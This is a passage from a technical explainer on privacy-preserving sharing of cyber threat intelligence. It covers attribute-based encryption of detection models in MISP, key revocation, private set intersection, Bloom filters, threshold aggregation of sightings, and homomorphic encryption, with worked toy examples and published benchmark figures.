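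This random number also prevents two members from pooling their keys. Suppose a Charlie at another company teams up with Dana, who works at Company123, so that together they have both attributes. If $r$ is 3 in Charlie's key and 4 in Dana's, his share becomes $3 \times 12 = 36$ and hers $4 \times 17 = 68$. Combining them gives $2 \times 36 - 68 = 4$, but removing Charlie's second mask requires $3 \times 7 = 21$, and removing Dana's requires $4 \times 7 = 28$. The real Charlie at Company123 has the same $r$ in both parts of his key, so his shares combine to $7r$, the value needed to remove his second mask.

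The original scheme encrypts the message but sends the access policy unencrypted with the ciphertext. A platform operator who can't open the model can still see that it was meant for Charlie at Company123.

### From the sender's model to the analyst's tools

The KU Leuven system in *Sharing Machine Learning Models as Indicators of Compromise for Cyber Threat Intelligence* adds a type of MISP object for detection models. The object holds the model file, its format and version, the labels the model can return and a SHA-256 hash. It can also carry sample code that turns raw traffic into inputs for the model. A second type holds traffic that a model misclassified, with the correct label.

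Encryption goes through TATIS, a proxy that sits between MISP and the programs that exchange data with it. A model reaches another organisation in these steps:

1. The sender attaches the model to a MISP event and chooses a policy.
2. The system encrypts the model with AES, a fast conventional cipher, under a random key. It encrypts any accompanying files individually.
3. The system encrypts the AES key under the policy and stores this locked key with the event.
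4. MISP copies the event to other servers as usual, and their databases hold only the encrypted versions.
5. The recipient's incident-response platform, TheHive, collects new events at regular intervals and shows them to an analyst as alerts.
6. The analyst, who has logged in and received a private key for their attributes, starts an extension of Cortex, TheHive's analysis engine. The extension unlocks the AES key and decrypts the model.
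7. Cortex tests the model on the organisation's own data, or the organisation installs it in its detection system.

Attribute-based encryption handles only a short key, however large the model is. Preuveneers and Joosen found that the two decryption steps together took less than 50 milliseconds. Deploying the model and running it on sample traffic took up to several seconds, partly because other software first had to convert the recorded traffic into inputs.

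The stored files grew by about 35% on average. About 33 percentage points of that came from Base64, the text encoding that MISP uses for attachments. Base64 turns every three bytes into four characters, so an unencrypted model would grow by that much too. Encryption added 2 to 3 points, mostly from the locked key, which takes up a few kilobytes. Compressing the models first made them 28% to 37% smaller, which would more than cancel the growth.

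These small tests ran MISP, TheHive, Cortex and TATIS in a virtual environment with 8 gigabytes of memory and two virtual processors, with a separate graphics card to run the models. The storage test covered three autoencoders. Opening one model was quick on this modest hardware, but the tests did not measure how the system would perform with hundreds of members requesting keys at once.

Complicated policies mainly slow down the sender. *Revocation-Ready CP-ABE Key Management for Blockchain-Based IoT Data Sharing* (Chiu, 2026) tested a similar combination of AES and attribute-based encryption on a laptop. Encrypting a key took 42 milliseconds under a simple policy with three conditions and 186 milliseconds under a mixed policy with six. Decryption took about 11 milliseconds in both cases.

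### Stolen accounts and the key issuer

An authorised recipient who decrypts the model has full white-box access and can search it for ways to evade detection. They can also pass the model on. Any weaknesses they find are sensitive too, so Preuveneers and Joosen recommend encrypting them under the same or a stricter policy.

Someone who steals a recipient's password gets the same access. Preuveneers and Joosen describe an attacker who tries stolen login details until one set works, then obtains that member's private key. The attacker could publish the AES key instead of the private key, which would make it harder to tell whose account they had used.

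The key issuer is a bigger risk because its master key can produce a private key for any policy. *Secure and Robust Cyber Security Threat Information Sharing* criticises centralised attribute-based encryption for this single point of failure. If the company that hosts MISP also issues the keys, encryption does not protect members from that company. The issuer also has to check that people have the attributes they claim. Under the example policy, anyone who convinces the issuer that they are an analyst can open the model, regardless of who employs them.

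This weakens the case for attribute-based encryption over a simpler design, in which a server stores the AES keys and gives them to permitted members. In Chiu's test, getting a key this way took 1.3 milliseconds, compared with 11.8 for attribute-based encryption. The server could also refuse a removed member's next request. But it has to be online whenever someone opens a new file, and whoever controls it can read everything. The key issuer in attribute-based encryption can also read everything, but it does not take part in each decryption, so a community can keep it away from the sharing platform and protect it more heavily.

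Several issuers can also share the work of handing out keys. A sharing centre might certify membership while each company certifies its own analysts. Letting every issuer run its own copy of the original scheme would be unsafe, because two people could combine their keys to pass as one person with the attributes of both. *Multi-authority Attribute Based Encryption* gives the example of Alice, who has a Rhode Island driving licence, and Bob, who studies at Brown University. Newer schemes try to prevent such combining without a central authority, but they are easy to get wrong. Prantl, Lauer and colleagues (2024), in *Security Analysis of a Decentralized, Revocable and Verifiable Attribute-Based Encryption Scheme*, found that malicious users of one published scheme could decrypt content without the required attributes, and proposed a repair.

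### Taking access away again

When an analyst leaves a company, their private key keeps working. The sender can't just exclude it, because many people may satisfy the same policy and the sender doesn't know all of them. Bethencourt and colleagues suggest putting an expiry date in each key and having the policy require that the date has not passed. A key that expires in March can't open a model encrypted in April. Short expiry periods limit the damage from a departure or theft, but members have to fetch new keys more often.

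Chiu numbers the periods and adds the current number to every policy. To remove a member, the issuer starts a new period and updates everyone else's keys. The owner then encrypts each AES key again under the new policy, leaving the large files unchanged. Chiu compared running this process once a minute with running it after every removal, for 200 files over three minutes with about 30 removals. Running it once a minute took 129 seconds of computation, while running it after every removal took 1,292 seconds.

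At the speed Chiu measured, updating 200 locked keys after one departure takes about 43 seconds, so a community could do it immediately. Giving every remaining member a new private key would probably take more work. For larger collections, *Multiparty Authorization for Secure Data Storage in Cloud Environments* (2025) describes proxy re-encryption, in which a semi-trusted outside party converts the ciphertexts for the owner.

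None of this takes back a model that someone has already opened, and Chiu acknowledges that revocation limits only future access. In his design, revocation may not even protect old files that the removed member never opened, because the old locked keys stay on a permanent ledger for auditing and contain the same AES keys as the new ones. A removed member who still has their old private key and can reach the ledger and the stored files can therefore open anything their old attributes allowed.

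MISP has a similar problem because copies of an event sit on many organisations' servers. To protect an unopened model properly, the owner would have to encrypt it with a new AES key and get every server to delete the old copy. For a detection model, it may be more practical to stop trying to protect the old version and release a retrained one under the new policy.

### Whole files or single fields

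An incident report often contains details for different audiences. Every member needs the address of the attacker's server, but perhaps only the sharing centre should see which of the victim's machines contacted it. TATIS can encrypt each attribute of a MISP event under a separate policy. *Attribute based sharing in cybersecurity information exchange framework* (2017) applied attribute-based encryption to STIX objects.

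Some newer systems control access less precisely. *TrustShare* (Ali, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) encrypts a complete file of indicators, stores it on a distributed file network and records its location on a shared ledger. *TIPS* (2024) also encrypts whole STIX files. One policy covers the whole file, so a recipient can open either all of it or none of it, and the sender has to split a report with several audiences into separate files.

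Encrypting individual fields under random keys, like salting each hash separately, stops MISP from linking events that contain the same address. This doesn't affect model files, because the KU Leuven object already turns off matching for them. For indicators, *Privacy Preserving Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Framework for Encrypted Analytics* (Astaburuaga, 2022) combines attribute-based encryption with deterministic encryption, which turns the same value into the same ciphertext under a given key. A server can then find matches without decrypting, but this reveals to its operator which events share a value. Anyone with the key can also run a dictionary attack on the addresses, as with a keyed hash.

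### Resisting quantum computers

A powerful enough quantum computer could break the pairings the original scheme relies on. An attacker could copy encrypted files now and open them once such a machine exists. By then a detection model would probably be out of date, but an incident report that names its victim could still do harm.

Researchers are building replacements on lattice problems, which they expect to resist quantum computers. *Ciphertext-Policy ABE for NC1 Circuits with Constant-Size Ciphertexts from Succinct LWE* (Liu, Zhang and Fu, 2026) describes one such construction. Covercrypt is a more practical option. The European standards body ETSI published its specification as *Efficient Quantum-Safe Hybrid Key Exchanges with Hidden Access Policies* (2025).

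Covercrypt gives every permitted combination of attributes, such as "analyst at Company123", its own pair of keys. Members receive the private keys for all the combinations they satisfy. Two members who pool their keys can open only what one of them could already open, because there are no keys for individual attributes that they could combine. Covercrypt protects the AES key with both a conventional elliptic-curve method and ML-KEM, a lattice-based standard, so an attacker has to break both to get the key. Covercrypt also hides the policy from outsiders, but this protection fails if either method is broken.

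According to ETSI, Covercrypt is about ten times as fast as existing attribute-based encryption for policies with fewer than ten "and" or "or" operations. It has also had more scrutiny than many schemes. *Security analysis of covercrypt* (Brézot, Hébant and colleagues, 2025) provides a formal security analysis and an open-source implementation. But the issuer still holds a master key, and removing a member means replacing keys and possibly re-encrypting old files.

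The number of combinations also grows quickly. Counting "any" as an option, a community with 300 organisations and five roles needs $301 \times 6 = 1{,}806$ key pairs. If policies could also name any of 2,000 individuals, that would rise to about 3.6 million, and the public key would take up roughly 3 gigabytes. Covercrypt therefore suits policies about roles and organisations. A sender who wants Charlie to have the model could encrypt the AES key separately with Charlie's public key.

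## Comparing threat indicators without revealing them

Attribute-based encryption suits a sender who already knows who should read an indicator. Two banks that suspect they have met the same attacker instead need a way to find out whether their lists of suspicious addresses overlap without handing them over. Exchanging hashes wouldn't keep the lists secret, because either bank could reverse the other's hashes by trying every address. Private set intersection lets the banks find the addresses on both lists while learning nothing else about each other's list except its length.

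### Two lists and two secret exponents

A well-known construction uses the mathematics of Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a method for agreeing on a secret over a public channel. It needs the same kind of group as attribute-based encryption, one in which recovering an exponent is infeasible. The example below uses remainders after division by 23, which is far too small for real use. Both banks use the same public hash function to turn addresses into numbers:

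| Address | On whose list | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 192.0.2.1 | Bank A | 2 |
| 198.51.100.7 | Both | 3 |
| 203.0.113.9 | Bank B | 6 |

Bank A picks the secret exponent 3, and Bank B picks 5. They then exchange these messages:

1. Bank A raises its two hashes to the power 3 and sends the results, 8 and 4.
2. Bank B raises those numbers to the power 5 and returns 16 and 12, in the same order.
3. Bank B raises its own two hashes to the power 5, shuffles the results and sends 2 and 13.
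4. Bank A raises those to the power 3 and gets 8 and 12.

Both of Bank A's final lists contain 12, so its second address, 198.51.100.7, is also on Bank B's list. The numbers match because the order of the exponents makes no difference:

$$(h^a)^b = (h^b)^a.$$

Bank A learns the shared address and the length of Bank B's list. Bank B learns only the length of Bank A's list, so it has to rely on Bank A to report the result honestly.

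To check a guess that Bank B's other address is 203.0.113.9, Bank A would have to work out whether the exponent Bank B applied to Bank A's hashes also turns 6 into 2. The protocol's security rests on the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption, which implies that nobody can do this efficiently in a suitable large group. Unlike a keyed hash, the protocol doesn't give either bank everything it needs to test guesses alone.

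Bank B can also hide the shared address by shuffling the numbers it returns in step 2, so that Bank A can see that one address matches but not which one.

### Looking up an indicator privately

A company that wants to check one domain against a security provider's list can use an oblivious pseudorandom function, a protocol for computing a keyed function whose outputs look random. The provider holds the key, the company supplies the input, and only the company learns the output.

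*Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) uses a version that needs one message in each direction. The company hashes its input and raises the hash to a random exponent, which it uses only once. The provider raises the result to the power of its secret key and sends it back. The company then undoes its own exponent. If the hash is 3, as in the example, the company's exponent is 3 and the provider's key is 5, the company sends 4 and gets back 12. In this group, raising to the power 4 undoes raising to the power 3, so the company arrives at 13, the same number the provider would get by raising the hash directly to the power 5. Finally, the company hashes this number together with its input.

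For a private lookup, the provider computes the function for every indicator on its list and publishes the outputs. The company checks whether the output for its own indicator is among them. The provider can't tell which indicator the company looked up, and the company has to contact the provider to test each guess.

A Bloom filter makes the published list much smaller. It is a row of $m$ bits, all set to 0 at first. To add an item, the provider applies $k$ hash functions, each of which points to one bit, and sets those bits to 1. To test an item, the company checks the bits that the same functions point to. A single 0 proves that the item is absent. If all of them are 1, the item is probably present, though other items may have set those bits. After $n$ items, the chance that an absent item passes the test is about

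$$\varepsilon \approx \left(1-e^{-kn/m}\right)^k.$$

For a Bloom filter holding 10,000 items with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the best choice is about 143,800 bits and 10 hash functions. The filter then takes up 18 kilobytes, however long the items are.

Preuveneers and Joosen also count on false positives to frustrate anyone who tries to search a filter by brute force. Someone who tested all 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses against this filter would find the 10,000 real entries among about 4.3 million false ones. But checking those matches against a second filter of the same list, built with different hash functions, would cut the false entries to about 4,300. Someone checking a single address will rarely be misled, because the filter wrongly reports an absent address as present only once in a thousand times.

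Private information retrieval goes further and lets a client fetch a whole record without the server learning which one. In the basic form, the server must process its entire database for each query, since skipping a record would reveal that the client had not asked for it. Preuveneers and Joosen describe a design by Dara and colleagues that combines this technique with homomorphic encryption, so users can query threat intelligence services without disclosing their browsing history or files. They also describe DNSBloom, which stores many users' domain lookups from a period in one Bloom filter. An analyst can later check whether anyone looked up a malicious domain, but can't see what each person visited.

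### Filling a list with guesses

These protocols don't check that an address came from a real log. Bank A could enter every address belonging to a company it suspects was attacked and learn which ones are on Bank B's list. Arpaci and colleagues call this input substitution and note that even protocols designed to be secure against malicious parties don't prevent it.

The computing time does little to deter a targeted search. In Preuveneers and Joosen's tests, comparing two lists of 10,000 items took 6.8 seconds. At that rate, checking a block of 65,536 addresses would take about 45 seconds, and checking all IPv4 addresses would take about 34 days.

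A limit on list length therefore has to apply to the total number of entries a member submits over a period. If it applied to each run separately, a member allowed 1,000 addresses per run could cover the block in 66 runs. A minimum length wouldn't help either, because a member who wants to check one domain can pad the list with invented ones.

Another option is for the protocol to accept only signed inputs. A sharing centre could sign each indicator it has vetted, but then it has to see the indicators, which the members may have wanted to avoid. For raw logs, a network sensor could sign every address it records. A determined member could get around this by sending packets with forged source addresses to its own sensor.

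Rate limits work best for lookups, where the provider takes part in every query. At 1,000 lookups a day, testing the block would take 66 days and testing all IPv4 addresses almost 12,000 years. With ten stolen accounts, an attacker could test the block in less than a week. Jacquet (2017), in *Privacy Aware Sharing of IOCs in MISP*, suggests also making clients do some computation. The server picks a small random key, replaces it after a short time or a thousand requests, and makes each client find the new one by trial and error. This takes an honest user little time, but someone testing millions of guesses has to do it thousands of times.

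In *Privacy-Friendly Collaboration for Cyber Threat Mitigation*, Freudiger, De Cristofaro and Brito (2014) consider it realistic to assume that participants will submit honest inputs, because organisations form lasting relationships and cheats eventually get caught. The protocol itself seems unlikely to expose cheats, since Bank B sees only the length of Bank A's list. An unusually long list might arouse suspicion, but Bank B would not notice a few well-chosen guesses.

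### Finding links between events in MISP

MISP links events that have matching attributes, forming a graph that analysts follow to see which incidents belong to the same campaign. Some links are missing because the attribute behind them is confidential. For example, two members may both have one event about a phishing email and another about a break-in, but only one member knows that the same server was behind both.

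Preuveneers and Joosen designed a protocol called private graph intersection to find such links. One member, the producer, knows links that another member, the consumer, would like to learn:

1. The two members run private set intersection on hashes of their confidential attributes. They learn which attributes they share, but not which of the other's events contain them.
2. Each member finds the links that these attributes create between its own events, and hashes the two event identifiers for each link. A second private set intersection shows which links both members already have.
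3. For links that only the producer has, it puts each combination of shared attribute and event identifier into a Bloom filter. The consumer tests its own events against the filter. A match shows that the producer's copy of an event contains an attribute missing from the consumer's copy.
4. The consumer's MISP uses these matches to infer further links. If two events both contain the attribute, they are also linked to each other.
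5. For attributes that only the producer has, the members first find out which events they share, with a third private set intersection.
6. The producer puts pairs of linked events into another Bloom filter, and the consumer tests every pair of shared events. It learns that two events are linked, but not which attribute links them.

Preuveneers and Joosen tested this on two public feeds with 1,817 events in total. Each side received 1,000 random events, of which 544 were the same, and marked up to 10,000 attributes as confidential. This is more than they expect in practice. They then deleted half the occurrences of the producer's confidential attributes from the consumer's copies of the shared events, so that there were links to discover. In a second test, each side had 1,500 events. With 10,000 confidential attributes, the steps took this long on one processor core:

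| Step | 1,000 events each | 1,500 events each |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare attributes | 6.8 s | 6.8 s |
| 2. Compare links | 0.2 s | 0.3 s |
| 3. Test attributes and events | up to 7.9 s | about 11.6 s |
| 5. Compare events | 0.7 s | 0.9 s |
| 6. Test pairs of events | 6.8 s | 15.5 s |

The running time of the last step grows fastest because the number of pairs rises with the square of the number of events. With ten times as many events, this step would take more than ten minutes.

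A trusted third party that sees both lists can do the comparison in step 1 in under 20 milliseconds, which is at least 300 times as fast. The speed difference matters little to two members who compare lists once a day, but it would matter more in a community where hundreds of members all compare lists with one another.

In a larger test, the producer had data from three malware feeds up to 19 May 2023, and the consumer's data stopped at the end of April. The consumer wanted to know which of its 19 million older indicators had appeared again in May. The producer sent a 235-kilobyte Bloom filter, and testing all 19 million indicators took about four minutes. The filter found all 48,552 recurring indicators with no false positives, although its designed error rate of 0.01% would suggest about 1,900. This was probably because the producer had made the filter for 100,000 items and used only half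 the space. For a half-full filter, the formula above gives about one expected false positive.

That accuracy makes secret contents easier to recover. Someone who tested every IPv4 address against such a half-empty filter would get only a few hundred false matches, and so would learn almost exactly which addresses were in it. The filter in step 3 is harder to search by brute force because each entry also contains a random 128-bit event identifier.

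Preuveneers and Joosen say that a consumer who enters invented attributes in step 1 may discover that the producer has them, but not which events contain them. This holds for events the consumer doesn't know, but the consumer has the identifiers for its own events and can run step 3 on them as an honest member would.

### Addresses seen by several organisations

When many organisations work together, they may want to reveal an address only if several of them have seen it. CANARIE, a network provider for Canadian research and education institutions, detects attacks on several institutions at once by flagging any outside address that connects to at least a set number of them within a certain time. According to Arpaci and colleagues, this rule catches 95% of such attacks, but the institutions must send CANARIE their connection logs in readable form.

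Over-threshold private set intersection applies the rule without revealing the other addresses. Arpaci and colleagues use the same kind of shares as attribute-based encryption. Suppose the threshold is two. Each address has its own straight line through zero, and a keyed hash of the address determines the slope. Institution 1 sends an aggregator, such as CANARIE, the line's value at 1, and institution 2 sends its value at 2. If both have the same address and its slope is 5, they send 5 and 10. The aggregator calculates $2 \times 5 - 10 = 0$, and the zero indicates a match. If institution 2 has a different address with slope 8, it sends 16, and the result is −6. A threshold of three works the same way with curves that take three points to determine.

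The aggregator doesn't know which values belong together, and trying every combination would take far too long. The institutions therefore use another keyed hash to position their values in tables, and the aggregator combines only values in the same position. When two addresses hash to the same position, the institution must leave one out. Each institution sends 20 differently arranged tables, which reduces the chance of missing a match to less than one in a trillion.

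Arpaci and colleagues tested the method on a week of logs from 54 institutions, in hourly batches and with a threshold of three. On average, 33 institutions took part in a batch, and the longest list had about 144,000 addresses. The aggregator's search took 170 seconds on average and 438 seconds at most on an 80-core server. The best earlier method would have taken several days. These times exclude table preparation, which was the slower part in a separate test.

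Each institution learns which of its own addresses reached the threshold. The aggregator learns how many such addresses there are and which institutions have each one, but not the addresses themselves. All institutions share the key for the hashes, so if any one of them gave it to the aggregator, the aggregator could run a dictionary attack on everyone's logs. A second version divides the key among several holders and uses an oblivious pseudorandom function. This version stays secure as long as at least one holder doesn't collude with the aggregator, but preparing the tables takes about ten times as long.

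Colluding institutions can also guess addresses. With a threshold of three, two of them can enter the same invented address and find out whether anyone else has it.

In *Collective Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection Protocols for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Guan, van Assen and Erkin (2024) point out that these protocols differ in who learns the result. In some, only one leading party learns it, or each party learns only about its own items. This suits software vulnerabilities, which an organisation would not want to reveal to others that don't have them. In the collective form, everyone learns every item above the threshold, so a member can block an attacker it has not yet encountered. Guan and colleagues built this form from existing protocols. On a laptop, a run took almost three minutes for five parties with 128 items each, and about 92 minutes for nine parties with 1,024 each.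 They consider this too slow for real threat intelligence, which can include millions of entries.

### Hidden indicators and counts of sightings

An investigator searching a compromised computer may not want to connect it to a provider's server. *Private Sharing of IOCs and Sightings* (Van de Kamp et al., 2016) proposes hidden indicators that recipients can test offline. Jacquet adapted them to MISP. The provider derives an encryption key from the indicator (such as an address and a port), a random salt and the recipient's personal token. It uses this key to encrypt 16 zero bytes followed by advice about the attack. The recipient derives a key in the same way from each connection in its logs and tries to decrypt the message. If the result starts with 16 zero bytes, the connection matches and the recipient can read the advice.

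The provider never learns what the recipient searched for. Each member's token also helps trace leaks, because a leaked indicator works only with the token of the member it came from. But as with salted hashes, recipients can still guess addresses offline. A slower key derivation slows this guessing, but it slows honest searches too. Jacquet added a Bloom filter to speed up the search, but an attacker can use the same filter to skip most wrong guesses.

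Members can also report sightings, the number of times they have seen an indicator. The total shows which threats are spreading, but the individual counts reveal who is under attack. A method by Van de Kamp and colleagues lets a central party learn only the total. The basic idea is that each member adds a random mask to its count, and the masks sum to zero. If three members have counts of 3, 0 and 5 and masks of 40, −15 and −25, they report 43, −15 and −20, which add up to 8.

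A total can expose a victim if everyone knows only one member was hit. MISP's *SACTI* (2022) describes a system from the Dutch research organisation TNO that publishes a total only if enough members report a count above zero. Members split their counts into secret shares, and the protocol checks this condition without revealing who reported what. TNO considers the running times realistic for 100 members and 10,000 indicators, but it simulated all members on one machine and calls the software unsuitable for operational use. The system also can't prevent false counts. If the minimum is five members, four dishonest ones can each report a 1, wait for a single victim to report, and subtract 4 from the published total to get the victim's count.

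### Whether private overlap helps to predict attacks

Predictive blacklisting forecasts which addresses will attack an organisation next, so it can watch or block them in advance. Other organisations' logs can improve the forecast, especially if they face the same attackers. Freudiger and colleagues tested whether organisations could find good partners by privately measuring how much their logs overlap.

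The experiment used two months of logs from DShield, a service that collects firewall records from volunteers. Each of 100 rounds picked 100 contributors at random and used a week of their logs to predict the next day's attackers. Of the 4,950 possible pairs, the 50 with the most attackers in common shared their records of those attackers. Contributors with a partner predicted 105% more attacks on average than they had alone. The improvement was only 58% when partners were chosen by overlap relative to the combined size of their lists, probably because this favoured partners with little data. Sharing only the records of common attackers worked almost as well as sharing everything.

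The private comparison was practical at this scale. Computing the size of the overlap between two lists of 200 addresses took 0.55 seconds, so comparing all 4,950 pairs one after another would take 45 minutes.

But Freudiger and colleagues counted only correct predictions. A blacklist that contained every address on the internet would have scored perfectly. Melis, Pyrgelis and De Cristofaro (2018), in *On Collaborative Predictive Blacklisting*, repeated the test with false positives included, on 15 days of DShield logs from 70 regular contributors. They also tried a method in which a coordinator groups organisations by their private overlap, and the members of each group then share records privately:

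| Method | Correct predictions | False positives | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own logs only | Baseline | Baseline | 0.26 or 0.28 |
| Central server sees all logs | Up to 99% more | 5 to 50 times the increase | At most 0.14 |
| Best 3% of pairs share common attackers | 13% more | 13% more | 0.28 |
| Groups share common attackers | 44% more | 31% more | 0.30 |
| Groups also share related attackers | 61% more | 355% more | 0.18 |

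The central server almost doubled the correct predictions, but its false positives rose 5- to 50-fold. Melis and colleagues give two slightly different scores for organisations that use only their own logs, and the best private method beats both by only a few hundredths. About four in five of the addresses it predicted did not attack the next day, though some may have been malicious but inactive. The gains also varied widely between organisations, and the method left out those that didn't fit well into a group, so only about 28 of the 70 took part at a time. When all 70 took part, the best score was 0.27.

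The gap between 105% and 13% probably has to do with who took part. Freudiger and colleagues averaged over organisations that had found a partner, in a sample dominated by small contributors. Melis and colleagues chose contributors with plenty of data of their own, who had less to gain. The lower figure is a better guide for a community of large companies.

Comparing every pair of organisations also takes a lot of computation and traffic in a large community. With 1,000 organisations, Melis and colleagues estimate that each would need about 16 minutes of computation and 1 gigabyte of traffic. They reduced this to 58 milliseconds and 120 kilobytes by having members encrypt their addresses under a shared key and having the coordinator compare the results. As with a keyed hash, this is safe only if no member gives the coordinator the key.

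## Computing on encrypted data with homomorphic encryption

Private set intersection shows members which items their lists have in common. A community may also want to total members' reports or score a file with a detection model, and both require arithmetic. Homomorphic encryption lets a server do this arithmetic directly on encrypted data, without being able to read it. The calculation takes much more time and memory than it would on unencrypted data, and somebody has to hold the key that decrypts the result.

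### Adding up encrypted sightings

The Paillier scheme can add encrypted numbers. It dates from 1999, and NCC Group's *The Paillier Cryptosystem with Applications to Threshold ECDSA* (2023) introduces it as a cousin of RSA. The owner of the key picks two large primes, $p$ and $q$, and publishes their product $n$. To encrypt a count $m$, a member picks a random number $r$ and computes

$$c = (1+n)^m \times r^n \bmod n^2,$$

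where "mod" means the remainder after division. The random number makes two encryptions of the same count look different. Without it, anyone could encrypt 0, 1, 2 and so on and compare the results, which is the dictionary attack that works on hashed addresses.

Multiplying two ciphertexts adds the exponents of $1+n$, and so adds the counts. Suppose three members have seen a malicious server 3, 0 and 5 times. With the primes 5 and 7, which are far too small for real use, $n$ is 35 and $n^2$ is 1,225:

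| Count | Random number | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 683 |
| 0 | 3 | 607 |
| 5 | 4 | 674 |

The server multiplies the three ciphertexts and keeps the remainder after division by 1,225, which is 194. The private key, as ECLib's *Paillier encryption* defines it, consists of two numbers. One is $(p-1)(q-1)$, here 24. The other is 19, which undoes multiplication by 24 when only remainders after division by 35 count. The key's owner decrypts the total in three steps:

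1. Raise 194 to the power 24 and take the remainder after division by 1,225, which gives 596.
2. Subtract 1 and divide by 35, which gives 17.
3. Multiply by 19 and take the remainder after division by 35. The result is 8, the total number of sightings.

The server can see who sent a report and when, but not whether the count was zero. Encryption protects the members' counts only if the server's operator and the key's owner are different parties that don't collude, because anyone with both the key and the individual ciphertexts can decrypt each one. The server also can't detect that a member has entered a million sightings, whether by mistake or on purpose.

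Sums like this are fast enough for practical use. *TIPS* describes an earlier system, PRACIS, that encrypts incident reports in the STIX format so that a server can total them. Its prototype handled up to 689 incidents a minute, against a typical load of 81. *In A World Of Privacy* (2022) uses a 2,048-bit $n$, which makes each encrypted count 512 bytes long.

Paillier can also multiply an encrypted number by a known one, by raising the ciphertext to the power of the known number. It can't multiply two encrypted numbers, so a server couldn't use it to apply an encrypted model to encrypted data.

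### Noise, depth and bootstrapping

Lattice-based schemes can multiply two encrypted numbers. Their security relies on the difficulty of learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving many linear equations when every right-hand side is slightly wrong. Without the errors, anyone with enough equations could solve them, just as a client can solve for the weights of a logistic regression.

A toy version with a single secret number $s$ shows the idea. To encrypt a count $m$, a member picks a random $a$ and a small error $e$, called noise, and publishes $a$ together with

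$$b = a s + 100m + e \bmod 1000.$$

With $s = 57$, the three sightings might look like this:

| Count | $a$ | Noise | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 4 | 988 |
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 230 |
| 5 | 7 | 3 | 902 |
| Total | 23 | 9 | 120 |

The server adds up the columns for $a$ and $b$. The key's owner then computes $120 - 23 \times 57$, which leaves 809 after removing multiples of 1,000. That is 8 hundreds plus the noise of 9, so the total is 8. Real schemes replace the single secret with a long list of numbers and have a public key so members can encrypt without knowing the secret.

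Noise adds up with each addition, and the answer stays correct as long as the total noise is below 50. Multiplication increases noise much faster. For example, the counts 3 and 5 become 304 and 503, with noise of 4 and 3, before encryption hides them. Adding them gives 807, which is 8 hundreds with a noise of 7. Multiplying them and dividing by 100 gives about 1,529, which is 15 hundreds with a noise of 29.

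Multiplicative depth, the number of multiplications that must follow one another, therefore matters most. Starting from $x$ and multiplying by $x$ seven times gives $x^8$ with depth 7, but squaring three times gives the same result with depth 3. Whoever sets up the system chooses a modulus large enough for the depth they need, and a larger modulus makes every ciphertext bigger and every operation slower.

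Bootstrapping removes the limit. The server receives an encrypted copy of the secret key and uses it to run the decryption procedure under encryption. This produces a new ciphertext of the same number with only a small amount of noise. Bootstrapping usually takes more computation than any other step, so designers of homomorphic programs try to avoid it or make it more efficient.

Three lattice schemes cover most uses. BFV computes exactly on whole numbers, which suits counts. CKKS computes on approximate decimals, which suits confidence scores and model training. It treats the noise as part of the rounding error, so in the example it would return 8.09 instead of 8. TFHE works on single bits or small numbers and bootstraps after nearly every step. It can also look up the number in a table while bootstrapping, which makes it the natural choice for comparisons such as "is the reply longer than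 935 bytes?"

### Asking a detector an encrypted question

A company wants to check a suspicious file with a detector that another member hosts, without revealing the file. The detector is the small linear one from the extraction example, with weights 2 and −1 and bias 0.5. The company computes the file's two features, say 1 and 2, encrypts them with its own public key and sends them to the server. Working on the encrypted values, the server doubles the first, subtracts the second, adds 0.5 and returns the encrypted result, 0.5. The company decrypts it and applies the sigmoid to get a confidence of 0.62. The server receives two ciphertexts and the company's name, while the company receives one number and none of the weights. Even Paillier is enough for this, because the server has its own weights unencrypted.

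The sigmoid becomes a problem when the server has to apply it under encryption. Training needs it at every step, to compare the model's current confidence with the correct label. The lattice schemes for arithmetic can only add and multiply, and the sigmoid contains an exponential and a division. Programmers therefore replace it with a polynomial that stays close to it over a chosen range. One that fits between −8 and 8 is

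$$\sigma(t) \approx 0.5 + 0.15012\,t - 0.001593\,t^3.$$

| $t$ | Sigmoid | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.575 |
| 2.5 | 0.924 | 0.850 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.885 |
| 15 | 1.000 | −2.62 |

Inside the range, the polynomial is somewhat inaccurate but puts every file on the correct side of 0.5. For inputs above about 9.7, its output drops below 0.5, so it would label the most obviously malicious files benign. A higher-degree polynomial can cover a wider range but needs more depth. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (Trocoso-Pastoriza, Mermoud and colleagues, 2022) found that the replacement affected precision noticeably only when the data contained many outliers.

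A decision tree is harder to run under encryption than a linear model because it consists of comparisons. With TFHE, the company encrypts each bit of a number separately. To test whether the number is greater than a threshold, the server starts with a result of 0 and works from the lowest bit to the highest. At each position, it combines the encrypted bit with the result so far, using AND if the threshold's bit is 1 and OR if it is 0. For the threshold 5 (101 in binary) and the number 6 (110), the result is 0 after the first step, 1 after the second and 1 after the third, and the final 1 means that 6 is greater. A reply length of up to 65,535 bytes has 16 bits, so comparing it takes 16 such operations.

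The server can't see the outcome, so it doesn't know which branch to follow. It has to evaluate both and combine them. If $c$ is the encrypted outcome, 1 for yes and 0 for no, the value at a branching point is

$$c \times (\text{value if yes}) + (1-c) \times (\text{value if no}).$$

A binary tree with 219 leaves, the size of the spam filter that Tramèr and colleagues copied, has 218 comparisons. An ordinary program makes only those on a single path. If every number has 16 bits and each operation takes around 10 milliseconds, a typical speed for TFHE on one processor core, all 218 comparisons take about 35 seconds per email. The server can spread the work over many cores or graphics cards, but scanning all of a large company's mail this way would still be expensive.

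Encryption hides the company's queries but doesn't stop the company from using the results to copy the model. For a linear detector, it even makes copying easier. The version of the protocol that needs the least computation returns the raw score, which is the most useful result for copying the model. Returning only a label would require the server to do an encrypted comparison. The company also computes the features itself, because extracting them from an encrypted file would take far too long, so it can encrypt any feature values without finding real files that produce them. The server could not detect that these values were made up, but it could still limit the number of queries.

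### Sharing the key and the results

When several members pool encrypted data, none of them should hold the whole key. In multiparty homomorphic encryption, each member creates its own secret share, and the public key corresponds to all the shares combined. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but decrypting requires a contribution from every member.

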